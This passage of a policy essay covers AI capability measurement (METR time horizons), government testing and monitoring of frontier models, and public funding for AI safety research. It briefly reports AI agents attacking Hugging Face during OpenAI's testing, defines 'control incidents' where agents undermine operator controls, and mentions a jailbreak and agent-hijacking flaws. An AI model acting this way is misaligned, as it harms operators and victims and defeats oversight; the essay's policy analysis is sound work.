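METR's time horizon is probably the best-known public measure of how fast AI is improving. To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and times them. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

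The best models have since become too capable for the test to measure reliably. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Four months later it added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the estimate of its limit depends on a few long ones, so a handful of results can change it substantially. METR can add longer tasks, but it has to find people to spend days on each of them.

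Even below 16 hours, the figures are rough. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for errors in the human completion times could lower the 50 per cent time horizons of frontier models by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range the best models of 2025 had reached. The topics of the tasks are public, so a developer could train a model for them, even by accident. A reader replied that six years of data and similar trends in other tests support the overall pattern. These points can both be right, since a measure can track progress over several years and still be unreliable for comparing models released a month apart.

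The time horizon is also a poor guide to work that is unlike METR's tasks, so an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of someone's job. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software. AI also does noticeably worse when people judge its work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

For some dangers, though, requiring a 50 per cent success rate is too strict. A hacker who can try repeatedly may need to succeed only once. If a model had a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. In practice, attempts are only partly independent. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another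 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

UK AISI's hacking tests are closer to a specific threat. Success on its apprentice-level tasks rose gradually, so British officials had about two years to watch that ability develop. Tests of graded difficulty let officials track progress this way because models generally master the easier grades first. But officials can't tell from a score on apprentice-level tasks how soon models will manage expert ones, and they learn nothing new from a grade once models complete nearly all its tasks.

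OpenAI's own classifications show how little time there can be between capability levels. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first "High" model for hacking, though only as a precaution. On 7 August, after a few days of tests on its unreleased Astra model, it announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, about seven months after the first High classification. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first public warning, it released the model with stronger protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

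OpenAI responded to the threshold by slowing the release and restricting the most powerful hacking functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistakenly interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

But OpenAI recognised that Astra had reached the Critical level only after building it. That was early enough to restrict the model's release, but too late for any rule about whether to train it. The company has acknowledged that danger can arise before release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Astra results and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards at every stage of training.

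The attack also showed that serious harm can occur before a model reaches the highest threshold. OpenAI said Astra was not involved (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*). Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on models that it had not placed at that level.

### How much warning a law would need

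Suppose a legislature reacts to a warning by passing a law that takes 18 months to come into force. If time horizons double every D months, they grow by a factor of 2^(18/D) before it does.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | A model with a 2-hour time horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.5 | about 23 times | about 45 hours |
| 7 months | about 2.6 | about 6 times | about 12 hours |

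The seven-month figure is the average since 2019, and the four-month figure allows for faster progress in recent years. At the faster rate, the law would apply to models far more capable than those that prompted it, and beyond the range that METR can now measure reliably.

The same calculation shows how large the safety margin has to be. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours. If the response takes 18 months, the trigger has to be below seven hours at the slower rate and below two hours at the faster one. GPT-5 passed two hours in 2025, but few legislators would have treated that as an emergency, and most people would have thought it was a false alarm. This is Yudkowsky's problem in another form, because a trigger low enough to leave time for a new law will be reached while the danger still looks remote.

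If the law is already in force and officials need only a month to apply it, time horizons will grow by about 19 per cent in that month at the faster rate. The trigger could then be set at 33 hours, close enough to the dangerous level for the evidence to be persuasive. Passing the law in advance therefore does more to make a warning useful than any likely improvement in the tests.

The calculation has several limits. A task that takes 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous, and no one has shown that any particular time horizon marks the start of a catastrophe. Progress could slow if developers run short of chips or money, or speed up as AI does more of the research. Eighteen months is also an assumption, since Congress could act faster after a disaster or not act at all.

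Errors in METR's estimates of current time horizons matter less than errors in the doubling time. With a four-month doubling time, AI will reach any given level about two months later if the true horizons are 30 per cent lower than METR's estimates, and about five months later if they are 60 per cent lower. After 18 months, horizons will be almost four times as long with a four-month doubling time as with a seven-month one.

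Different abilities will also reach the same level at different times. A field where time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than in software is five to seven doublings behind. If it improves at the same rate as software, it will reach software's current level in about two years at the faster rate, or three to four years at the slower one. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists forum likewise expected advanced abilities to emerge unevenly. An official who waits for AI to match people at everything could therefore still be waiting years after AI has become dangerous at hacking.

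### Which thresholds give usable warning

Officials can learn about a large training run before it starts, so training compute is useful for deciding which models to test, but not for deciding which are dangerous. Tests of specific skills such as hacking can show an ability growing over a year or two, as UK AISI's tests did. Such tests give usable warning if testers see models before release and keep adding harder tasks, and if a response is already in place.

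Automated AI research is harder to detect in time. It could speed up progress in every other ability, so a warning about it would be especially valuable, but the best evidence is inside AI companies. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it was partly guessing how much of the change came from AI. Barnett thinks the danger may be less obvious than that of a model that can do harm directly, so companies may be more willing to build a system that automates AI research. Governments are likely to recognise this threshold only after a company has crossed it, unless the company has to report how much of its research AI does.

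AGI is the least useful threshold. Its definition is disputed, the abilities it covers develop years apart, and testers might need months to confirm it. Governments that waited for AGI to become visible before acting would probably still be arguing about whether it had arrived when companies were already using it.

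## What governments have learned from monitoring and testing AI models

Officials can respond to a dangerous capability only if they know about it, and AI companies hold much of the evidence. Since 2023, Britain and the United States have sought that evidence mostly by asking companies to share it.

### The 2021 proposal

In 2021, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that AI kept surprising governments because they lacked detailed and timely information about it. Officials mostly learned about AI by convening experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow and haphazard.

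They wanted governments to measure AI products already in use and to track new capabilities. Testers would check, for example, whether a product worked equally well for different groups of people. Officials would follow research through published papers, scores on standard tests, and each project's computing power and funding. Tracking who used large amounts of computation would show who was likely to build the most capable language models. Governments could use this information to check products against existing rules, publish rankings, direct research grants and get early warning of risks.

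Testing can improve an AI product without a ban, at least when the results are public. In 2018, an academic audit found that commercial facial recognition systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. In 2019, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems, found significant differences between demographic groups, and published 1,200 pages of supporting analysis.

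Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor AI systems that were already on sale, with only the access an ordinary customer would have. They explicitly rejected privileged access to companies' internal work. Customers can't examine a model that is still in training or internal testing, so later programmes had to ask for more access.

The two also warned that a government might set up a "measurement body" that produced information nobody in government used. They predicted that if governments did nothing, new AI systems would catch policymakers off guard and lead to hurried, badly informed laws.

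### Compulsory reports under Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 went further than that proposal. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release anything. In 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

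Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule. The order had lasted less than 15 months, according to the dates in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is too short to judge whether the reports would have given useful warning. But the voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024 survived the change of president that ended the compulsory reports, so a legal commitment that depends on an executive order can be less durable than a voluntary one.

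### Testing by agreement

The British government founded UK AISI within its technology department in November 2023. No statute gives the institute a right to inspect models, so it depends on developers to supply them. It publishes results that compare many companies' models over time, such as how well the models perform on hacking tasks. Those comparisons are useful because each developer mainly tests its own models.

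Its American counterpart, CAISI, began inside NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025, but the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* found that its main work had changed little. It still tests models for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon.

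Under the 2024 agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every frontier developer. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

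Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. This matters because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to carry one out. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. But a count of 40 evaluations is weak evidence that the testing works. The announcement didn't list the models, describe the findings or mention any release that a test had delayed.

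CAISI has little funding for this work. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. That would put UK AISI's budget at around $80 million, which is still less than some single models cost to train.

CAISI has also been unstable. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to his former employer, Anthropic, because the administration was in a dispute with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. By August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI models. In November the Associated Press reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that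 the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others think reporting to it could bring the centre more money and influence.

The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still produces guidance. In October, it and two other agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take, without instruction, significant actions that compromise their operator's controls, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Officials produced this usable definition within months of the attack on Hugging Face, but companies do not have to report incidents that meet it.

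Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding. If the bill became law, a later president could rename the centre but could not abolish it without Congress.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, the kind of surprise Whittlestone and Clark had predicted. A draft executive order would have asked developers to give the government access to such models 90 days before release. Trump abandoned that draft, Tom's Hardware reports, and on 2 June signed an order that asked for up to 30 days.

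Executive Order 14409 is the clearest attempt so far to monitor frontier AI without licensing it. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets out four steps.

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking and related abilities, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides after consulting other officials.
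3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. CAISI might still test such a model under its separate agreements.

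The order adds that nothing in this section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limit applies only to the section itself, so officials can still restrict a model under another law. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government in court.

The order came with no new money. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

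### A framework kept secret

The White House said it had finished the framework for these reviews by its August deadline but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials then previewed it to executives from companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

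Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people at the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration participate.

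Companies at the briefing could not scan or photograph the document, so they have to work partly from memory. According to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, they still didn't know how to begin a review or who would see their models. One source described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason does not apply to the definition or the procedure. Unless these are published, nobody outside the process can tell whether a model reached the threshold or whether officials responded as promised. Smaller developers also worry that a few dominant companies are shaping the rules, and that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", according to Fortune (2026).

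The framework also exempts open models, even though nobody can undo their release. Administration officials told companies they were considering extending it to them, according to Mitchell. Even then, the framework wouldn't reach Chinese developers, because it relies on companies that want to be in the US government's "good graces", as a source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

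Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This saves testers from examining versions that will soon change, but they may see a model only after it has been used internally for months. A review just before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents carried it out during OpenAI's own testing. The framework has no process for publicly reporting such incidents, whereas EU law requires the most advanced developers to report serious ones to regulators.

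### Whether release now needs approval

The administration signed an order stating that it did not create a licensing requirement, then restricted two companies' models within weeks. The dates below come mainly from Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

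| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signed Executive Order 14409 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including employees of American companies, from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 13 June | Anthropic suspended both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government allowed a restricted release of Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request |
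| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic |
| 8 July | Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 the "green light" for a broad launch |

The reasons for restricting Anthropic are disputed. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the weakness was narrow and the risks no different from those of models already on the market, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The administration blamed the company's "recklessness", according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked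 group had used Mythos.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of Trump, argues that together these steps amount to a licensing system. Its best evidence is that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, announced the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as "bad news" and said it was happening at the government's request. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had reason to think that refusing could harm the company. Insurance Journal (2026) also concluded that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime its own order ruled out. The legal commentary site Mondaq was more cautious, saying that taking part might prove close to mandatory because a company that declined could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

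There is also evidence against the claim. The order imposes no penalty for declining a review, open models are exempt, and many companies with less advanced systems appear likely to be left out. The Commerce Department's directive applied to models that Anthropic had already released, so it was closer to a product recall than to a licence. The directive lasted less than three weeks, and the wider launch of GPT-5.6 came only 12 days after the limited one. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting AI model oversight, saying such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". But the firm wrote before the order had a number, so the denial is poor evidence of what officials did later that month.

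The few American companies with the most advanced closed models probably can't safely release one over the government's objection, because officials have shown that they will use export controls. But no law requires permission, and not every developer needs it. Applicants for an ordinary licence can usually see the criteria and appeal against a refusal. These companies can do neither, and a president could use the same pressure to favour friendly firms. The think tank accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to make that power temporary and open to challenge in court.

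The main lesson about monitoring without regulating is that the policy broke down quickly. Ten days after their president had disavowed licensing, officials moved to stop a released model they thought was dangerous. They had to use export law, which is designed to control what foreigners can obtain. The restriction therefore shut out foreign staff at American companies and overseas security teams, but in principle left Americans free to use the model.

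### Whether monitoring found or changed anything

Government testers have found problems that a developer had missed. In September 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another weakness to take control of the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the two flaws within one business day. It also credited UK AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

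These successes depended on cooperation, because outsiders would have found it much harder to study the safeguards without OpenAI's help. But they became public because OpenAI chose to announce them, and a company has little reason to publicise a finding that embarrasses it. Outsiders have had even less information since CAISI stopped publishing.

It is harder to show that testing has changed a release. Government pressure clearly delayed GPT-5.6 and interrupted access to Anthropic's models. But this happened before the August framework existed, and officials cited no published test result or threshold that either company's models had crossed. The episode shows that a government can stop a release, but it provides little evidence about whether government tests are good enough to base that decision on.

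There seems to be no public example of a leading American developer refusing a test and releasing its model anyway, so the consequences of doing so are mostly unknown. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026 after the company refused a different request, to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the Pentagon's move "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware. Other companies may have learned from this that refusing the government is dangerous, even when a request is officially voluntary.

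Britain's access to new models has been weaker, despite UK AISI's larger budget. In September, the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the institute, though testing was under way again the next month.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

Companies can withdraw voluntary access to their models, and they have the strongest reason to do so when a model is alarming and outside testing matters most. The usual argument against compulsory access is that governments would lose the cooperation that makes testing useful. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to make its engineers explain how the model works, prepare a version without safeguards or mention a worrying result that nobody asked about. Companies might supply only the minimum the law requires and send lawyers to the meetings.

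This reply has some force, since the flaws in ChatGPT Agent came to light through close cooperation. But cooperation in 2026 was not entirely voluntary, because the companies knew what officials could do to them. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing by CAISI, which suggests that at least one leading developer would keep cooperating if the law required testing. A law could also require a minimum, such as access to every frontier model before release and to the developer's own test results, and leave deeper joint work to voluntary agreements.

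AI testing is often compared to car safety testing. The US highway safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards, as the Associated Press notes. It can test a car that is already on sale without the manufacturer's cooperation. Officials can likewise test a released AI model as ordinary customers, as Whittlestone and Clark proposed. They need the developer's consent, or a law, only to examine a model before release or without its safeguards. Those are the most important tests for frontier models, so the case for requiring developers to allow testing is stronger for these models than for ordinary AI products.

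The administration has instead given more of the work to auditors whom the companies hire. In early December the signatories of the White House accord agreed to appoint external auditors by the end of the year. They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors could see more of a company's internal work than CAISI can with $10 million a year. But the accord is voluntary, and the companies choose who audits them.

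## What public funding of AI safety research has delivered

Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but working out how to make it safe takes further research. Many people who oppose regulating AGI want governments to fund that research, as McGinnis did when he proposed grants for "friendly AI". Britain and the United States now run several such programmes.

### Why companies underinvest in safety research

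Suppose a method for detecting when a model deceives its users would cost $10 million to develop and save each of five AI companies $4 million. The research is worth doing because it would save them $20 million in total, but no single company would spend $10 million to save $4 million. Each would prefer to wait for another to pay. Economists call such knowledge a public good because any number of developers can use it at once and it is hard to stop them from using it after publication. Private funding falls even further short of the research's value if most of the harm from unsafe AI would fall on the public. A government can pay for the research and give everyone the results.

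Public money can also pay for findings that a company would rather keep to itself, such as evidence that its main safeguard doesn't work.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, makes a different argument. Its report *AI Forge* (2026) argues that companies neglect some national security problems because solving them lacks "immediate commercial payoff". For example, the armed forces need AI agents that can work with classified data without leaking it, but few other customers do. If DARPA is right, companies would neglect this work even if they could keep the results secret, because the market is too small.

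Companies have some reasons to pay for safety. Customers want models that follow instructions, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have all supported a British government fund for safety research. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said the field needed independent teams testing different assumptions. The case for public funding is therefore strongest for work that does little to improve a product or might embarrass the company selling it.

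### What the programmes have funded

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, invited proposals in February 2023 for its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) programme, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF announced awards of $10.9 million for 11 projects, funded partly by charitable money. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, gave the programme $5 million.

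Most of the 11 projects deal with systems that learn to control robots, vehicles, power systems and other equipment. One team at the University of Virginia, for example, planned to find rare but realistic road situations in which self-driving software fails, and then correct the software. Only two deal mainly with AI that generates text or other content. This balance matches the concerns of 2016, when the National Science and Technology Council described moving AI safely from the "closed world" of the laboratory to the "open world" as a major challenge, but it is less suited to the risks from today's language models. NSF's announcement describes only what the researchers planned to do, so it is not evidence of what they achieved.

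UK AISI began with 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting critical infrastructure and other social systems from AI failures, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on AI misuse and safeguards, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund is intended for research that would not happen without the grant.

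Its largest scheme, the Alignment Project, funds research on alignment, or making AI reliably act as people intend. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Canadian and Australian government bodies also contributed. The British government promised a second round of grants for that summer. By August, however, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

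The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has the largest budget of these programmes. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. The original idea was to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that demanded mathematical evidence of safety. For an electricity grid, the process would work roughly like this:

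1. Engineers build a mathematical model of the grid.
2. People specify what counts as safe, for example a maximum probability of a blackout compared with doing nothing.
3. The AI proposes a way to control the grid, along with a certificate, which is mathematical evidence that the proposal meets the specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate. Checking one is much easier than finding one, so people don't have to trust the AI that produced it.

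The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If engineers leave a common type of equipment failure out of the model, the AI can prove that a dangerous plan is safe. ARIA therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions.

The agency changed the plan in late 2025 because AI progressed faster than it had expected. It cancelled an £18 million award for a non-profit to develop the AI itself and moved the money into tools for writing and checking proofs. It now focuses on computer security and accepts proposals for verified software on a rolling basis, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Funded teams will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break what they build.

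Safeguarded AI's clearest achievements so far are intermediate. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. Older work provides better evidence that this kind of research can succeed. About a decade ago, a DARPA programme called HACMS showed that software with mathematical proofs of its properties could be made "meaningfully secure", in the words of David Dalrymple, who was directing Safeguarded AI when he made the remark. He was not a neutral judge, because he was speaking for an agency that was about to appoint the former head of HACMS as its chief executive. Even by his account, the method must become faster and cheaper before it can be widely used.

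The newest American programme, AI Forge, is a joint effort by DARPA, NSF and CAISI. Its 15 research challenges cover understanding how models reach their decisions, keeping them under human control, and making them resistant to attack. Eight frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the challenges at a workshop in January 2026. Projects in the first cycle last 12 months and can cost up to $1.5 million each. By late August, 129 institutions were taking part but no project was active, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*.

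### How much money this is

The table converts the British figures at an assumed $1.30 to the pound. It leaves out AI Forge, which had made no awards by August, and the salaries of UK AISI's own researchers.

| Programme | What the figure counts | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | The 11 announced awards, including charitable money | $11 million |
| UK AISI, first 20 grants | The maximum for every grant | $5 million |
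| UK AISI, Challenge Fund | The budget at launch | $6.5 million |
| Alignment Project | The first round, including company and charitable money | $35 million |
| ARIA, Safeguarded AI | The whole programme, from 2024 to 2027 | $77 million |

The total is about $135 million over several years. It may count some money twice, because ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project. It also includes private donations and research on robots and secure software, so it is a generous measure of public spending on frontier model safety. It is not a world total, and it leaves out public funding for AI research in general.

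These programmes are large compared with philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest charitable funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The first round of the Alignment Project is worth almost three times as much, although its grants may cover more than one year of work.

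Public funding for AI safety research is tiny compared with commercial investment in AI. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, about 2,100 times the total in the table. Companies' own spending on safety is harder to compare, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

The gap between public and commercial spending shows that public programmes can't cover every problem that a fast-growing industry creates, so funders have to choose the problems that companies are least likely to solve themselves. It doesn't show how much public money would be enough, because much of the commercial money pays for chips and data centres, and a small team can sometimes find a serious flaw or develop a useful technique cheaply.

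### Whether grants can keep up

Researchers applied to the first round of the Alignment Project by 10 September 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, and the government announced the awards more than five months later. AI Forge has been slower. The White House called for such a programme in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but no project had begun 13 months later, so the first 12-month projects can't finish before late summer 2027. Over 13 months, METR's time horizons would grow almost fourfold if they doubled every seven months, and more than ninefold if every four.

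Grants can be faster. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists a timetable of about eight to ten weeks from first application to decision for the Challenge Fund. Officials also work with shortlisted applicants on their proposals, so speed doesn't have to mean less scrutiny. DARPA and its partners plan to revise the AI Forge challenges every six months.

ARIA's change of plan shows a different danger, that a funder may pay for something companies are about to produce anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had come to expect many of the AI capabilities in the cancelled part of the programme to arrive soon "by default". He also thought the agency would probably have rejected every applicant. Stopping was sensible, and few public bodies would have done it so quickly. But ARIA had already paid teams to spend three and a half months writing detailed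 proposals.

Some research keeps its value for much longer. A mathematical proof doesn't become false when a better model appears, and the HACMS results may be more useful now that AI can help write proofs. Slow grants are therefore a bigger problem for studies of particular models than for basic theory.

### Computing power and access to models

Academics can do a lot of safety research without training a frontier model, but they often need to run one many times. The Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT. Divided equally among 60 projects, that would be about £83,000 each, which could pay for many experiments on existing models but would be far too little to train a new frontier model. AI Forge provides computing on top of its $1.5 million project budgets and sets no fixed limit per project, so researchers have to justify their requests.

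Access to the models themselves is harder to buy. Researchers who study how a model fails over a long series of tasks may only need to send it questions and record the answers. But finding the internal process that caused a decision usually requires the model's weights, which developers of closed models keep private. Researchers can study open models instead, and some of what they learn will apply to closed ones, but they can't be sure it applies to the newest and most capable systems until a developer lets them check.

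AI Forge tries to solve this by bringing companies into the programme. University teams in the first cycle work through the cloud instead of running models on their own equipment. Cloud access could be enough for experiments on model behaviour, but how much the teams can learn about a model's internal workings will depend on what the companies agree to share. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project.

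### Whether safety research speeds up AI

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. ARIA will release its proof tools freely, and Dalrymple said AI companies could use them to train models to reason better. A proof checker gives a model feedback that is hard to cheat, because a proof has to cover every case, while ordinary software tests cover only some. Dalrymple called this a "win-win", because models that are better at proofs would also make the safety tools more useful.

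His argument is plausible for computer security, because software with fewer flaws is harder for anyone to attack. It is less reassuring to someone who worries about AI systems that automate AI research, because better reasoning could bring such systems closer. ARIA can't take the tools back after releasing them.

American officials have openly combined the aims of making AI safer and more capable. Erwin Gianchandani, an assistant director of NSF, said AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security, according to DARPA's announcement of *AI Forge* (2026). One of AI Forge's 15 challenges is how to evaluate AI that makes scientific discoveries. Such evaluations could reveal mistakes and also help developers build better systems. A government that wants its funding to reduce risk therefore has to compare how much each project improves safety with how much it speeds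 up AI development. Refusing to fund any research with commercial uses would be a mistake, because companies are more likely to adopt a safeguard that also improves their products.

### Whether developers use the results

A company will usually adopt a safeguard if it gains more than it pays. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year to run, saves the company $2 million and prevents $20 million of harm to the public, so the company has no financial reason to use it. If research cuts the cost to $1 million, the company will probably adopt it without any law. If the cost falls only to $3 million, it probably won't, even though the public would gain far more than the company would lose.

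Some of the AI Forge research could reduce the delays that safety checks cause. DARPA warns that approving every action of an AI agent in advance could cause "prohibitive" delays. It suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions and checking the others afterwards. Companies would find that easier to accept, but a company competing to sell the fastest agent might still leave out a check that slowed its product slightly.

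ARIA's original plan depended on agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers, which the agency hoped a successful demonstration would build. By May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, thought timely international agreement had become less likely, according to *Safeguarded AI*. She moved the programme's focus to helping society withstand AI risks. ARIA had also assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which *Safeguarded AI* acknowledges turned out to be wrong. More money for gatekeepers would not have solved either problem, because both depended on what developers and governments chose to do.

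So far there is little public evidence that grants from these programmes have changed a frontier model, partly because most of the research is recent and a developer might adopt a published technique without announcing it. Companies helped choose the AI Forge challenges, which should make the results more relevant to them, but that doesn't commit them to using inconvenient results.

Funding can reduce risk without AI developers' cooperation. Dalrymple suggested a mathematically verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from attacks over the internet. A grid operator could install one regardless of what AI companies did. Grants can also train independent specialists, publish weaknesses in existing safeguards and make good safeguards cheap enough for companies to adopt voluntarily.

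Funding can't ensure that a company uses a safeguard that makes its model slower, less capable or later to market, so someone has to require it. A government can do that as a customer by buying only AI that meets a standard, and the agencies behind AI Forge are well placed to do so. But a purchasing rule covers only what the government buys. It would take a law to cover models that a company uses internally or sells to private customers, and that law could require only safeguards that already exist.

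## How expert self-regulation worked in earlier technologies

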